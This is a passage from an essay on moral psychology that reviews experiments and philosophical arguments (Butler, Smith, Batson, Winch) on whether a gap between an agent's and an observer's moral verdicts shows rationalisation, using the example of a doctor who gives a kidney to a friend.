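|---|---|---|---|
| Is it obligatory to shoot the one? | Undergraduates | 19% | 53% |
| Is it obligatory to shoot the one? | Philosophers | 36% | 9% |
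| Is it permissible to throw the switch? | Undergraduates (Nadelhoffer and Feltz) | 65% | 90% |
| Is it permissible to throw the switch? | Philosophers | 89% | 64% |

The philosophers' answers also depended on who was acting, but in the opposite direction from the students'. Students endorsed killing one person to save several less often when they would be doing the killing than when someone else would, while philosophers endorsed it more often. Neither group was simply lenient or strict with itself. The students, for example, were less likely to say that they were allowed to kill, which is strict, but also less likely to say that they had to, which frees them from a terrible duty.

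These samples are very small. With 40 students, the percentages in the table are possible only if 4 of 21 said yes for "you" and 10 of 19 said yes for Jim. If one more student in the first group had said yes, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the test Tobia and colleagues used. The reproducibility project did not include their experiments, and the students' result resembles the one that failed to replicate.

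If the percentages were accurate, they would be a reason to rely less on such verdicts. Nobody answered both versions, so we can't show that any particular student was inconsistent. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 34% of students would answer differently about Jim and about themselves. An act that is obligatory for Jim should also be obligatory for anyone else in exactly his position, so each of these students would be wrong about one of the two.

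One might reply that the positions differ, since philosophers might think they would act from better motives than Jim or have a stronger duty to take on morally difficult tasks. Tobia and colleagues answer that this would justify the philosophers' verdicts only if philosophers held these beliefs about themselves and the beliefs were true. They cite evidence that ethicists behave no better than other people. A more modest reply is that we can demand a horrible sacrifice of ourselves but not of a stranger. This could explain why philosophers found shooting obligatory more often for themselves than for Jim. It does not explain why they found throwing the switch *permissible* more often for themselves than for John, because allowing John to throw it demands nothing of him.

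Changing "John" to "you" may also be an unreliable way to change someone's point of view. Ernst, Kronbichler and Meyer (2026), in *The perspective-simulating mind*, asked people who had just judged a trolley case how they had pictured it. When judging whether the act was acceptable, about 55% of those who reported a clear viewpoint had imagined the scene through their own eyes, and the rest had watched it from outside. When the question was whether they would do it, the figure was about 70%. If some people who read "you" still picture the scene as spectators, an experiment that changes only the pronoun could miss a real difference between agents and observers.

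*Neural correlates of moral judgments in first- and third-person perspectives* (2014) reports that judging from the two perspectives engages partly different areas of the brain. The hippocampus, which is important for memory, was active only in third-person judgements. This might mean that people draw on memories when they judge somebody else. The study does not show that people reach different verdicts from the two perspectives, or which verdicts are better.

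### Judging an act and choosing it

A log of decisions records what someone chose, which may differ from what they thought acceptable. Tassy and colleagues (2013) gave 240 people a set of 24 dilemmas. Some participants said whether an act was acceptable, and others said whether they would do it. The number of people the act would benefit affected neither kind of answer. The participant's closeness to the potential victim affected choices more than judgements.

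If closeness changes what people would do more than it changes what they find acceptable, then in the kidney case "Ben over Ana" is a poorer guide to the doctor's judgement than the same entry would be if both patients were strangers. But people in the experiment were only predicting whether they would harm someone close to them, while the doctor was actually deciding whether to help a friend.

Ernst and colleagues assigned 156 people online to either the switch case or the footbridge case and asked each person both questions. The paper's supplement reports the answers, except for the number who found pushing acceptable, which has to be calculated from other statistics.

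| Case | Found the act acceptable | Would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch (74 people) | 58 (78%) | 63 (85%) |
| Footbridge (82 people) | 16 (20%) | 3 (4%) |

In the switch case, at least five people said they would flip the switch but did not call it acceptable. In the footbridge case, at least 13 people said that pushing a stranger off the bridge was acceptable but that they would not do it. These 13 people need not have been inconsistent, since someone can think an act is acceptable without thinking it is required or wanting to do it.

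A refusal to push is therefore very weak evidence that someone thinks pushing is wrong. Even if the three people who would push were all among the 16 who found it acceptable, 13 of those 16 (81%) would refuse, as would everyone who found it unacceptable. The likelihood ratio would be 1 divided by 0.81, or about 1.2. A decision to push would be much more informative, but hardly anyone makes it.

*Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm* (2024) adds some evidence that choosing and judging depend on different things. The researchers gave people either lorazepam, a drug that reduces anxiety, or a placebo. To measure judgement, they asked participants whether an act was permissible for other people and whether it was permissible for themselves. The drug affected people's choices in moral dilemmas but not their judgements. Similarly, a doctor's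 anxiety could affect which patient gets the kidney without affecting which patient the doctor thinks should have it.

### When the consequences are real

In *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas* (2015), participants who considered the footbridge case preferred jumping off themselves to pushing somebody else. They only had to imagine the sacrifice, so their preference doesn't establish that they would actually jump.

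In a study by FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012), participants could keep a sum of money or give some of it up to reduce the electric shocks another person would receive. People who believed the money and shocks were real behaved more selfishly than people's answers to imaginary versions suggested. When the researchers described the imaginary situation in more detail, the answers moved closer to real behaviour. Part of the gap between what people say and what they do may therefore come from missing context. Someone who hears only "Would you hurt a person for money?" has to guess how much money and how much pain are involved, and may picture something much worse than the experiment.

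Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) staged a trolley problem with mice. Participants stood before two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The five would receive a painful electric shock unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The shock was fake, but participants did not know this. Of these participants, 84% pressed the button, whereas 66% of people who only read about the situation said they would. Participants' answers to other imaginary dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button.

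In both experiments, people were more willing to cause or allow harm than hypothetical answers suggested. But those who kept the money benefited themselves, while those who pressed the button reduced total pain. Hypothetical answers therefore don't err consistently towards selfishness or altruism. The mouse experiment also compared real choices with hypothetical choices, not with moral judgements. Some people may have pressed the button while thinking it was wrong, and others may have thought they should press it but been unable to.

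Gold and colleagues compared people's moral judgements with their choices in laboratory trolley problems with real consequences. In one paper (2014), Chinese participants were less willing than British participants to sacrifice one person's interests for five others', and were also less likely to call doing so right. In another (2015), participants judged some ways of harming the one person to be worse than others, but their decisions did not reflect these differences. A person's moral views may therefore help to predict roughly how they will act, but not which distinctions will affect their decisions.

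All these experiments used small harms, such as brief shocks and modest losses, for ethical reasons. The results give an observer reason to doubt that an imagined choice matches a real one, but they cannot show how much larger or smaller the difference would be for a doctor deciding which of two patients gets the only available kidney.

### Students who cheated

Someone who only imagines standing beside a railway switch has done nothing that needs excusing. A better test of whether people go easy on themselves compares the judgements of people who have really done something questionable with those of observers judging the same act. Waltzer, Samuelson and Dahl (2024), in *The centrality of reasoning in moral judgments*, did this with cheating at school and university.

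Researchers interviewed 60 American undergraduates about the most recent time each had done something that might count as cheating. One student had pieced together a school essay from Wikipedia and changed a few words. The students said whether they had thought the act was okay at the time and whether they thought so now. They also rated the act from 0 ("really bad") to 10 ("really good").

Looking back, 41 of the 60 students (68%) said what they had done was not okay. Only 25 (42%) said they had thought so at the time. Of the 32 students who answered a question about responsibility, 28 held themselves at least partly responsible. These results count against the view that people usually talk themselves out of their guilt. But the interview may partly explain them, because admitting fault to a researcher is more comfortable than defending plagiarism. Students could also choose which act to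 count as their most recent, and may have left out the ones they were most ashamed of.

Waltzer and colleagues then turned each account into a short story about a student with a different name, including the student's own reasons. A second group of 60 students each judged eight of these stories, which gave 480 comparisons between someone who had cheated and someone who had not been involved. The original students rated their own acts at 3.6 on average, and the outsiders rated them slightly more kindly, at about 4.1.

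The outsiders reached the same verdict as the person who had cheated in 283 of the 480 comparisons, or 59%. Waltzer and colleagues take this as evidence that the two groups' judgements aligned, but it is a low figure. Suppose that the outsiders had also said "not okay" 68% of the time but had paid no attention to which story they were judging. They would still have agreed with the original students about 56% of the time, since

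0.68 × 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.32 ≈ 0.56.

Students and outsiders rated the students' acts about equally severely overall, but a student's rating of their own act was of little use in predicting how severely outsiders would rate it. The correlation between a student's rating and the outsiders' average rating was only 0.13, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none, and it was not statistically significant.

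The outsiders had less information because the stories averaged 224 words and left out most of what the students knew. In a further study, Waltzer and colleagues gave 98 students versions of 16 stories with one detail changed, such as whether the teacher had allowed students to help each other. These students said the act was okay 61% of the time when the detail favoured the cheater and 33% when it did not. A missing fact could easily produce a disagreement unrelated to self-interest.

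When the students recalled how they would have rated their acts at the time, the average was 5.1, about a point higher than the outsiders' 4.1. By the interview, the students' average had fallen to half a point below the outsiders'. If these memories are accurate, the students were more lenient than outsiders when they cheated and stricter afterwards. Waltzer and colleagues did not test this comparison, and people may misremember their former opinions, perhaps to show how much they have improved. The difference matters for interpreting a log because the entry "Ben over Ana" dates from the moment of decision, and a stranger would be trying to infer the doctor's judgement at that time. The doctor might be much more self-critical in an interview a year later.

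### How observers use the agent's opinion

Observers who learn what the agent thought of an act could treat this as evidence about the act. For example, an observer who hears that the doctor thought it was wrong to choose Ben might become more confident that it was. Schwartz and Inbar (2023), in *Is it good to feel bad about littering?*, ran three studies, with 302, 391 and 1,092 participants, to test what observers do.

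Participants read about people who did things like litter, gossip, speed or eat meat. For example, some read only that Kyle occasionally litters, while others also read that he does or does not believe littering is wrong. Participants rated how wrong it was for Kyle to litter, how good a person he seemed, and how acceptable they found littering in general. This table compares the ratings, on seven-point scales, of participants who were told the agent's opinion with those of participants who were not.

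| Study | Wrongness of the act if the agent thinks it wrong | Wrongness if the agent does not | Agent's character if the agent thinks the act wrong | Character if the agent does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.15 | 0.00 | +0.11 | −0.17 |
| Second | +0.15 | +0.04 | +0.36 | −0.22 |
| Third | +0.16 | +0.03 | +0.20 | −0.20 |

Participants thought slightly better of people who disapproved of what they were doing, but slightly worse of the actions themselves. The changes in wrongness in the "does not" column are not statistically significant.

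If participants were treating Kyle's opinion as evidence about littering, hearing that he thinks it is wrong should have made them more confident that it is, and hearing that he sees nothing wrong with it should have made them less confident. Only the first happened. Hearing that he sees nothing wrong with littering did lower their opinion of his character, so we can't explain the missing second effect by saying that they all already assumed this about someone who litters.

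Schwartz and Inbar suggest instead that people think it wrong to violate one's own moral standards, even when the act would otherwise be fine. The ratings of acts in general support this. After reading about an agent who thought an act wrong, participants rated the act slightly less acceptable in general in the first study, but not in the second. In the third, they rated the act in general before reading about the agent, so the agent's opinion could not have influenced that rating. If participants had been learning from the agent whether the act was wrong, their view of the act in general should have changed more consistently, not just their view of the agent's doing it.

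The third study also found that the agent's disapproval made more difference to participants who thought the act generally acceptable. Schwartz and Inbar expected this, because hypocrisy hardly worsens an act that is already terrible. But this result supports their explanation less strongly than the others do, because we would expect a similar pattern if people did treat Kyle's opinion as evidence. Someone who already thinks littering is terrible would learn little from finding out that he agrees.

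Observers can reasonably learn little about the ethics of littering from Kyle, a stranger who litters, because most people already have a view and he has no special knowledge. But the doctor had read both files and perhaps met both patients, so the doctor's opinion could be worth much more to an observer. These studies do not show that observers would ignore that opinion, but they do show that an observer who condemns an act more strongly after learning that the agent disapproved of it may be condemning the agent's inconsistency, without having changed their view of the act.

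Observers do give a lot of weight to what agents believe about the *facts*. *Mental states* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Fiery Cushman in 2008 in which people judged an act wrong mainly to the extent that the agent wanted to cause harm and believed harm would follow. How much harm followed mattered little. Agents usually know what they wanted and expected, but observers have to guess. An observer who wrongly thinks the doctor expected Ana to die without the kidney could disagree with the doctor about the choice even if both apply the same standard.

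### How large is the gap?

The evidence does not show that people generally judge their own acts more leniently than the same acts by others. In the trolley case, students were 25 percentage points less likely to permit themselves to act than to permit someone else, but this result failed to replicate. In a small sample, philosophers were more likely to permit themselves to act, by about the same amount. People who had really cheated judged themselves more harshly than outsiders judged them, by about half a point out of ten. A modest gap in either direction could still exist, and it may depend on the kind of act, who is judging and how long ago the agent acted.

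There is better evidence for a gap between what people judge acceptable and what they say they would do, but this gap has no single direction either. In trolley problems, more people say they would throw the switch than call it acceptable, while fewer say they would push the stranger than call that acceptable. The size of the gap depends partly on how close the agent is to the people affected, and imaginary choices are an unreliable guide to real ones.

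An average gap also explains little about any particular disagreement. The students who cheated and the outsiders differed by half a point on average, yet they reached opposite verdicts in 41% of comparisons. Most of those disagreements must have had other causes, such as missing details or different views about how much rules matter. So an observer who disagrees with the doctor can't attribute the disagreement to a general habit of excusing oneself. The friendship with Ben is a more specific reason for suspicion, because it gave the doctor a motive to favour one answer. None of the trolley experiments gave participants such a motive, but experiments on fairness have, by letting people profit from their own verdicts.

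## When does a gap between agent and observer show rationalisation?

The doctor's friendship with Ben was a motive for favouring him, but people with such a motive can still judge fairly. According to *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016), people rationalise when they favour a conclusion because of something with little bearing on its truth, such as self-interest, and that factor then biases their search for reasons. The reasons they settle on don't include that factor.

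In one of their examples, a newspaper seller accidentally gives Dana a $20 note in change instead of a $1 note. She notices at once. Walking away, she thinks that someone who can't hand out correct change shouldn't be selling newspapers, that he sold her wet papers last week, and that almost everyone keeps extra change. If she had seen another customer receive the $20, she would have thought it plainly wrong for that customer to keep it.

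Dana believes what she tells herself, at least for the moment, and Schwitzgebel and Ellis don't count a deliberate lie as rationalisation. Suppose a colleague challenges the doctor about the kidney. The doctor's answer could have at least four explanations.

| What happened | What the doctor says | What the doctor thinks |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | "Ana's test results ruled her out." | Ben should have had the kidney. The doctor misread the results and will reconsider if someone points this out. |
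| Excuse | "It was wrong, but I had been awake for 30 hours." | Ana should have had it. |
| Lie | "Ben was sicker." | Ana should have had it. |
| Rationalisation | "Ben was sicker." | Ben should have had it, though the doctor would not have found this reason good enough for a stranger. |

A doctor who makes an excuse agrees with the observer that the choice was wrong, so there is no gap between their verdicts. A doctor who falsely claims to believe the choice was right says the same thing as one who has rationalised it and does believe it, so an observer who hears only their words can't tell them apart.

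Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two tests. The first is whether the doctor would have been just as confident without the stated reason. If Ben had not been sicker, would the doctor have found another argument for him, or chosen him without one? The second is whether the reason would have seemed sufficient if the doctor had not preferred Ben. These tests identify symptoms of rationalisation but don't define it, because even a strongly biased person may give up a conclusion after failing to find a plausible reason for it, or may happen to find a reason good enough to have convinced them without the bias.

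Looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion is not always a fault. If an ice cream manufacturers' group published a study claiming that ice cream adds three years to life, you could reasonably expect it to be flawed and look for the flaw. You would be arguing for a conclusion you already favoured, but the study's funding would have given you good reason to favour it.

People can also rationalise before they act. Hindriks (2015), in *How Does Reasoning (Fail to) Contribute to Moral Judgment?*, describes a driver who notices he is speeding, realises that this puts others at risk, and then decides it is fine because everyone else is speeding too. He uses the argument to let himself carry on. So even if the doctor had written down, before the operation, a reason for choosing Ben, its timing would not show that it persuaded the doctor.

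### Butler and Smith on self-deceit

Butler gives the classic argument for trusting observers over agents in his eighteenth-century sermon *Upon Self-Deceit*. He starts from the biblical story of King David, who committed adultery with Bathsheba and had her husband killed. The prophet Nathan tells David about a rich man who had many flocks but took a poor man's only lamb to feed a guest. David angrily declares that the man must die, and Nathan replies, "Thou art the man." Nearly a year had passed since the crimes, and Butler finds no sign in the story that David had felt any remorse.

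David could recognise an injustice when he thought someone else had committed it. Butler's explanation is that people attend to their own side of a question and so never learn what there is to say on the other. They think about what they have done in order "to find out reasons to justify or palliate it", so thinking harder does little to help them.

Butler thought people deceive themselves more easily where their duties are vague. Everyone knows what theft is, but nobody can say exactly where strict justice ends and oppression begins, so people have more room to decide in their own favour about oppression. Similarly, a hospital that told its doctors to use their judgement about who gets a kidney would leave them more room for self-deceit than one that told them to choose whoever had waited longest.

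He also observed that people readily admit that friendship can bias their judgement, but are slower to admit that self-interest can. He did not think that friendship always biases us in a friend's favour. Goodwill towards someone may blind us to his faults, or may make us look harder at whether he is as faultless as we wish.

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Adam Smith described conscience as an attempt to see our conduct as an impartial spectator would, an imagined observer with no stake in the matter. He thought we do this badly both before and after we act. When we are about to act, passion allows us only brief glimpses of how things look to anyone else. Afterwards we are calmer, but it is so unpleasant to think ill of ourselves that we often turn away from the facts that would condemn us. We may even revive our old resentments to keep feeling justified.

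Smith's remedy was to rely on general rules, which we form by watching how other people behave and how we and others react to it. A furious man might think his enemy's death a small compensation for an insult. But if he has seen other people take revenge and been horrified, he will have resolved never to do it, and that rule may stop him even when his judgement in the moment would allow it. A doctor who decided years ago that friendship must not count is similarly protected, provided the doctor remembers the rule when it applies.

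Smith's and Butler's arguments support trusting a well-informed observer with nothing at stake over an agent who has something at stake. An ignorant or partisan observer has a much weaker claim to be believed. Smith wrote that we would have to reform if we saw ourselves as others see us, or as they would see us "if they knew all", and someone who has read two medical files does not know all. He also warned that real spectators can be partial, since friends are indulgent and members of a political faction share one another's hatreds.

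### When people profit from their own verdicts

Psychologists have tested these ideas by letting people benefit at someone else's expense. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* distinguishes two gaps that researchers have measured as moral hypocrisy. One is between judgement and conduct, where people do what they judge to be wrong. The other is between two judgements, where people condemn someone else more harshly than themselves for the same act.

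A gap between judgement and conduct need not involve rationalisation. In *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (2025), 61 people chose between earning more money and giving fewer electric shocks, sometimes to an anonymous person. At least a week later, they rated how blameworthy someone else was for choosing the more harmful and profitable option in the same situations. Many blamed others for the kind of choice they had been willing to make themselves. But people who do this may also think badly of their own choices.

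The psychologist Daniel Batson designed a simple way to study the temptation to look fair without being fair. *In a Very Different Voice* (1997) reports three small studies with 80 women students in all. Each student was given two tasks, one with attractive consequences and one dull, and had to assign one to herself and the other to a second participant. In the study that did not mention morality, 16 of 20 gave themselves the better task.

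In another version, participants could flip a coin. Ten of 20 did so, and nine of those ten ended up with the better task, as did nine of the ten who didn't flip. A fair coin would favour at least nine people out of ten only about 1% of the time, so some of those who flipped almost certainly ignored or reinterpreted the result. People who had flipped the coin and taken the better task also rated their decision as more moral than people who had taken it without flipping.

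One innocent explanation is that these higher ratings came from people who had won the coin toss honestly. Batson, Thompson and Chen tested this in *Moral hypocrisy* and found no support for it. Another is that participants had honestly mixed up which side of the coin stood for which task. But in an earlier paper from Batson's group, also titled *Moral Hypocrisy*, even a clearly labelled coin did not produce fair results.

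In Batson's experiments, making people aware of themselves could make them act more fairly. When participants sat facing a mirror, those who flipped a coin to assign the tasks got the better task exactly half the time. But self-awareness had the opposite effect when nothing had reminded participants of moral standards beforehand. They then adjusted their standards to fit their behaviour, and acted less morally. Of Batson's findings, this one most resembles rationalisation, because the participants seem to have changed what they counted as fair to suit what they wanted.

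Some of the coin-flippers may have been pretending. *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* reports three studies with 256 people, in which participants were willing to let a coin decide who got the money only if they could fudge the result. It concludes that hypocrites do not deceive themselves. If so, someone who cheats on the flip and calls the outcome fair is lying, and lying produces the same gap between agent and observer as rationalisation would.

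### Judging one's own unfairness

In an experiment published in 2008, Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno of Northeastern University had people judge their own real acts. Participants had to divide an easy task and a tedious one between themselves and the next person, and could either let a computer assign the tasks at random or choose for themselves. Begley, in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, reports that 87 of 94 people took the easy task. On a seven-point scale, they rated the fairness of their own conduct 4.5 on average, while people who watched someone else do the same thing rated it 3.1.

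People who think it is fine to take the easy task are more likely to take it, and this could produce a gap without any bias. But it can't explain much of this gap, because only seven of the 94 declined the easy task. Even if all seven would have given the act the lowest possible rating of 1, the group's average would have fallen only from 4.5 to about 4.2.

Some participants had to remember a string of seven digits while they gave their ratings. They judged their own act to be as unfair as the same act by someone else (Northeastern University, 2008). The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Working to Ignore Our Vice* (2008) that if people automatically judged their own acts more kindly, keeping their minds busy should not have removed the difference. People seem to react to their own act at first as they would if someone else had done it, and then need mental effort to excuse themselves,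 which is what we would expect if they were rationalising.

The evidence from later studies is mixed. Valdesolo and DeSteno published a related experiment with 76 participants in 2007, which found, according to Northeastern University, that people extended the leniency they showed themselves to members of their own group, even when the group was new and trivial. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* (Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel, 2024) repeated this experiment online with 610 people and did not reproduce the original findings. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*, once the researchers excluded people who had chosen the harder task, participants generally thought that members of the other group had acted as fairly as they had themselves. FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy* lists this as the only replication of the 2007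 study and classifies it as a failure.

*When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (2025) tested the effect of remembering digits, which Robertson and colleagues did not test. In it, 150 students judged everyday misdeeds that they or someone else had supposedly committed. The table shows how much more leniently they judged themselves than others.

| What students did before judging | Self–other gap |
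|---|---|
| Memorised an easy string, such as 3333333 | 0.495 |
| Memorised difficult strings, such as f594jn8 | 0.030 |
| Did a tiring task that required self-control | 1.005 |

The difficult strings almost eliminated the gap, as in 2008. But the tiring task, which is also supposed to make people rely more on intuition, doubled it. In a further study, both procedures increased the gap when people were in a bad mood. The researchers suggest that memorising strings uses up the attention people need to make excuses, whereas the tiring task weakens their self-control. They may be right, but then we can't assume people judge themselves more honestly whenever they have less opportunity to think. These students were also judging imagined acts, from which they gained nothing.

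There is reasonable evidence that people can judge themselves leniently when they benefit from an act, and some evidence that they do it by reasoning. The evidence that they do it reliably is weaker. An observer who knows only that the doctor had a friend on the list should therefore take rationalisation seriously as an explanation for the gap, but also consider others.

### Innocent explanations

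An accusation of double standards is justified only if the cases are alike. Rai and Holyoak (2011) discuss President George W. Bush's decision to commute the prison sentence of Lewis Libby, a White House aide. Critics called the decision hypocritical because Libby had received the minimum sentence the law allowed, and the administration was pressing for mandatory minimum sentences for everyone else. The accusation fails if Libby's case differed from the others in a relevant way. Similarly, before comparing the doctor's verdict with the observer's, we need to know that they were judging the same thing.

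**The agent may know more.** Knobe and Malle, in *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*, discuss a person who flies into a rage at a mild insult. An observer who doesn't know that the insult was the latest in a long series may conclude that the person is irritable. Knobe and Malle argue that agents usually know only a little more than observers about a situation they both took part in, but far more about their own reasons. The doctor may have seen at the bedside that Ben was getting worse, which a file written the day before would not show.

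Rationalisation casts doubt on the agent's knowledge of their own reasons. If the doctor says "I chose Ben because he was getting worse", the observer can check with a nurse whether Ben was getting worse, but can't check in the same way whether this was why the doctor chose him. So the observer should be quicker to accept the doctor's extra information about Ben than the doctor's account of their own motives.

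**The agent may have duties or permissions that the observer lacks.** If the doctor were donating their own kidney, friendship would be a good reason to give it to Ben, and an observer who had never met him would be wrong to insist on Ana. But this kidney belonged to the hospital's patients collectively, and doctors who allocate organs are normally expected to set friendship aside. This explanation therefore works only if the doctor had some further duty to Ben, such as keeping a promise the hospital had made to him.

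**The agent and the observer may be judging different things, one the act and the other the person.** Knobe and Malle ask why Jessie punished her son. "Because she thought he broke the window" describes her reason, while "because she is a tyrant" describes her character. Similarly, an observer who says "that was wrong" may mean that a doctor with a friend on the list should have asked a colleague to decide. The doctor, defending the choice, may mean only that Ben had the stronger claim. Both could be correct, in which case they have not disagreed.

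### Can two people rightly reach different verdicts?

In these examples, the doctor and the observer differ in what they know, what they owe or what they are judging. The philosopher Peter Winch argued in 1965 that two people could rightly reach different verdicts even without such a difference. His example was Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*. Billy, a young sailor on a warship, is falsely accused of plotting mutiny. Unable to speak, he strikes and kills his accuser. Captain Vere believes that Billy is innocent before God but that military law requires his death, and has Billy hanged.

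Winch said that in Vere's place he would have found it morally impossible to condemn Billy, and he did not mean that he would have lacked the nerve. Yet he did not think Vere had acted wrongly. On Winch's view, a person deciding what they themselves must do partly discovers what is and is not possible for them, and someone else in the same situation could seriously reach the opposite answer without either being mistaken.

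This conflicts with a principle accepted by Henry Sidgwick and R. M. Hare, that if an act is right for one person, it is right for anyone in a relevantly similar position. A defender of the principle can reply that Winch and Vere have different characters, so their positions are not relevantly similar. This reply saves the principle but makes it much less useful for criticising anyone, since no two people have exactly the same character.

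Winch did not hold that whatever a person thinks right is right for them. His argument is most plausible when agents face a hard choice between serious moral demands and lose something by their verdict. Vere gains nothing by hanging Billy and suffers for it. If the doctor says "I could not have let Ben go without, though another doctor might rightly have chosen Ana", the doctor may have made the kind of discovery Winch describes. But a person who wanted to help a friend would also like to believe this. Winch's argument gives the observer a reason not to infer "the doctor was wrong" from "I would have chosen Ana", but it gives no reason to think that the doctor was right.

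Amartya Sen offers a different way for both parties to be correct. He pointed out that the sun and the moon look about the same size to anyone viewing them from the earth, whoever they are, though this depends on the viewer's position. Sen argued that some moral evaluations depend on position too. A man deciding whether to kill someone may have reason to regard the killing as worse than a bystander need regard it, because he would be the killer.

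Sen's idea explains a gap only if the observer can come to agree about how things look from the doctor's position. Someone on the moon can work out how large the sun appears from the earth. Similarly, an observer can ask whether any doctor choosing for the hospital with a friend on the list would have good reason to rank Ben first. If not, the difference in position does not justify the doctor's verdict, though it may well have caused it. Even if others in the doctor's place would judge alike, that is not enough to justify the verdict, because most people might be tempted to favour a friend.

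### The observer's own bias

The gap may also come from the observer's bias. In a second experiment, Robertson and colleagues asked 606 American Democrats and Republicans to judge how fairly people had assigned the easy and tedious tasks. Participants thought members of the opposing party had acted less fairly than members of their own, even though the tasks had nothing to do with politics. An observer who dislikes the doctor, or is related to Ana, might condemn the choice of Ben for that reason alone.

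Observers may find this hard to notice because people tend to think they are less biased than others. Franz (2022) points out in *Moral Responsibility for Self-Deluding Beings* that even people who accept that self-deception is common find their examples of it mainly in other people. We treat our own account of why we reached a verdict as authoritative, and other people's accounts of it as guesses we may reject.

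This can turn a single disagreement into lasting distrust. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine that Sara sees Camila rationalising and becomes wary of her. When Sara learns that Camila thinks she is the one rationalising, she becomes warier. Camila notices this and becomes warier of Sara in turn. Schwitzgebel and Ellis add that being quick to accuse other people of rationalising can itself be a rationalisation, since it gives us an excuse to ignore what they say.

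### What a gap shows

To see how far a gap should change an observer's mind, suppose that doctors with a friend among the patients rationalise in 30% of their decisions, and that a competent observer disagrees with them 70% of the time when they rationalise and 30% of the time when they do not. These figures are illustrative, since there is no straightforward way to measure how common rationalisation is.

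Out of 100 such decisions, doctors would rationalise in 30, and the observer would disagree with 21 of these. The doctors would not rationalise in the other 70, and the observer would disagree with 21 of those too. So

P(rationalisation | gap) = 21 / (21 + 21) = 0.5.

The gap raises the probability that the doctor was rationalising from 0.3 to 0.5, which still leaves an even chance that the doctor was not. Agreement would lower the probability to about 0.16 but would not rule out rationalisation, because the observer would agree with the doctor in 9 of the 30 cases of rationalisation and 49 of the other 70. A doctor who rationalises may still choose the patient with the stronger claim, or the observer may share the doctor's bias.

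The result depends heavily on how often observers disagree with agents who are not rationalising. In the study of students who had cheated, outsiders disagreed with the student in 41% of comparisons. If observers disagreed that often with doctors who were not rationalising, the gap would raise the probability of rationalisation only to about 0.42. If the observer were Ana's cousin and disagreed with 60% of such doctors, the probability would rise only to 0.33.

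The observer should also avoid counting the friendship twice. It is already the reason for starting at 0.3 instead of a lower figure for doctors in general, so the observer can't add it as another reason for suspicion after finding the gap.

### Signs that would strengthen the case

Evidence of how the doctor judges the same act when someone else does it could raise the probability well above 0.5. Nathan got such evidence by telling David a story that David did not realise was about him. An observer could do the same by describing a colleague at another hospital who chose a friend to receive a kidney, with the medical details taken from Ana's and Ben's files. A doctor who condemns the colleague but defends the choice of Ben is treating like cases differently.

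Whether the gap shows rationalisation depends on what the swap changes. If the observer describes two strangers and the doctor now prefers the one who resembles Ana, then friendship affected the choice of Ben. But friendship would also affect the choice of a doctor who sincerely believes that friends have special claims, and that doctor need not be rationalising. Such a doctor would also approve of the colleague who favoured a friend, whereas Dana would disapprove of another customer who did what she did.

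Asking the doctor to imagine the swap is less revealing. Butler recommended putting oneself in the other person's place, but admitted that people can apply this rule dishonestly. Batson (2008) reports in *Moral masquerades* that even imagining oneself in another's place appears to have limited effects. A person may also pass the test because an earlier rationalisation now shapes how they judge others. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine that Dana later sees Julio keep extra change from a café. She remembers deciding that it was fine for her to do this and consistently concludes that it is fine for him.

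Another sign is that the doctor's reasons change while the conclusion stays the same. Suppose the doctor says Ben had waited longer, learns he hadn't, says he was sicker, learns he wasn't, and then says he would recover better. Schwitzgebel and Ellis's first test is for this pattern. But an honest doctor can also do this after responding to something real in Ben's case without being able to say what it was. Hindriks notes that it can be rational to keep a view even when one can't think of a good argument for it.

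It is more suspicious when a person changes how much a *kind* of reason matters in order to reach the same result. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe a 2002 study by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner, in which participants assessed imaginary college applicants and ranked admissions criteria by importance. When a Black applicant had excellent school results but poor test scores, participants who had scored high on a measure of prejudice tended to say that test scores mattered more. When the Black applicant had good test scores but mediocre school results, they tended to say that school results mattered more. Either ranking would have been respectable by itself. An observer would have to compare the doctor's reasons across cases to detect the same pattern, and might find that the doctor gave more weight to waiting time when a friend had waited longest and to urgency when a friend was sickest.

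The observer can also check whether disagreements track what the doctor stands to gain or lose. Suppose the observer reviews 40 of the doctor's choices between strangers and disagrees with four, then reviews ten in which one patient was a friend and disagrees with six, all decided in the friend's favour. An observer who only cared more about urgency than the doctor would probably have disagreed at about the same rate in both groups. One respectable explanation for the difference is that doctors know more about their friends. The doctor may know, for instance, that Ben takes his medicine reliably, which would affect how long the kidney would last.

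This is why it matters whether the disagreement persists once the information is shared. If the doctor tells the observer about Ben's reliability and the observer then agrees, the gap came from ignorance. If the observer has heard everything and still disagrees, ignorance can't explain the gap. But the doctor may mention only what favours Ben, perhaps having never looked for anything comparable about Ana, so the observer should ask the same questions about both patients. Even with the same information, two people may disagree because they weigh urgency and waiting time differently, so persistent disagreement is not conclusive evidence of rationalisation.

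The table adds these signs one at a time, starting from the probability of 0.5 that followed the gap. The percentages are again invented.

| Sign | How often it appears with rationalisation | How often without | Probability of rationalisation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict changes when the roles are swapped | 60% | 20% | 0.75 |
| The reasons change while the conclusion stays | 50% | 25% | 0.86 |
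| The gap tracks the doctor's stake | 60% | 20% | 0.95 |
| The gap survives shared information | 80% | 40% | 0.97 |

The last figure is too high if the signs tend to occur together for other reasons. For example, a doctor who is unknowingly more generous towards people they know may both fail the role swap and disagree with the observer more often about friends. If we count those two signs as one, the final probability falls to about 0.92. A missing sign should also lower the estimate. On these figures, if the doctor passes the role swap, the probability drops from 0.5 to about 0.33.

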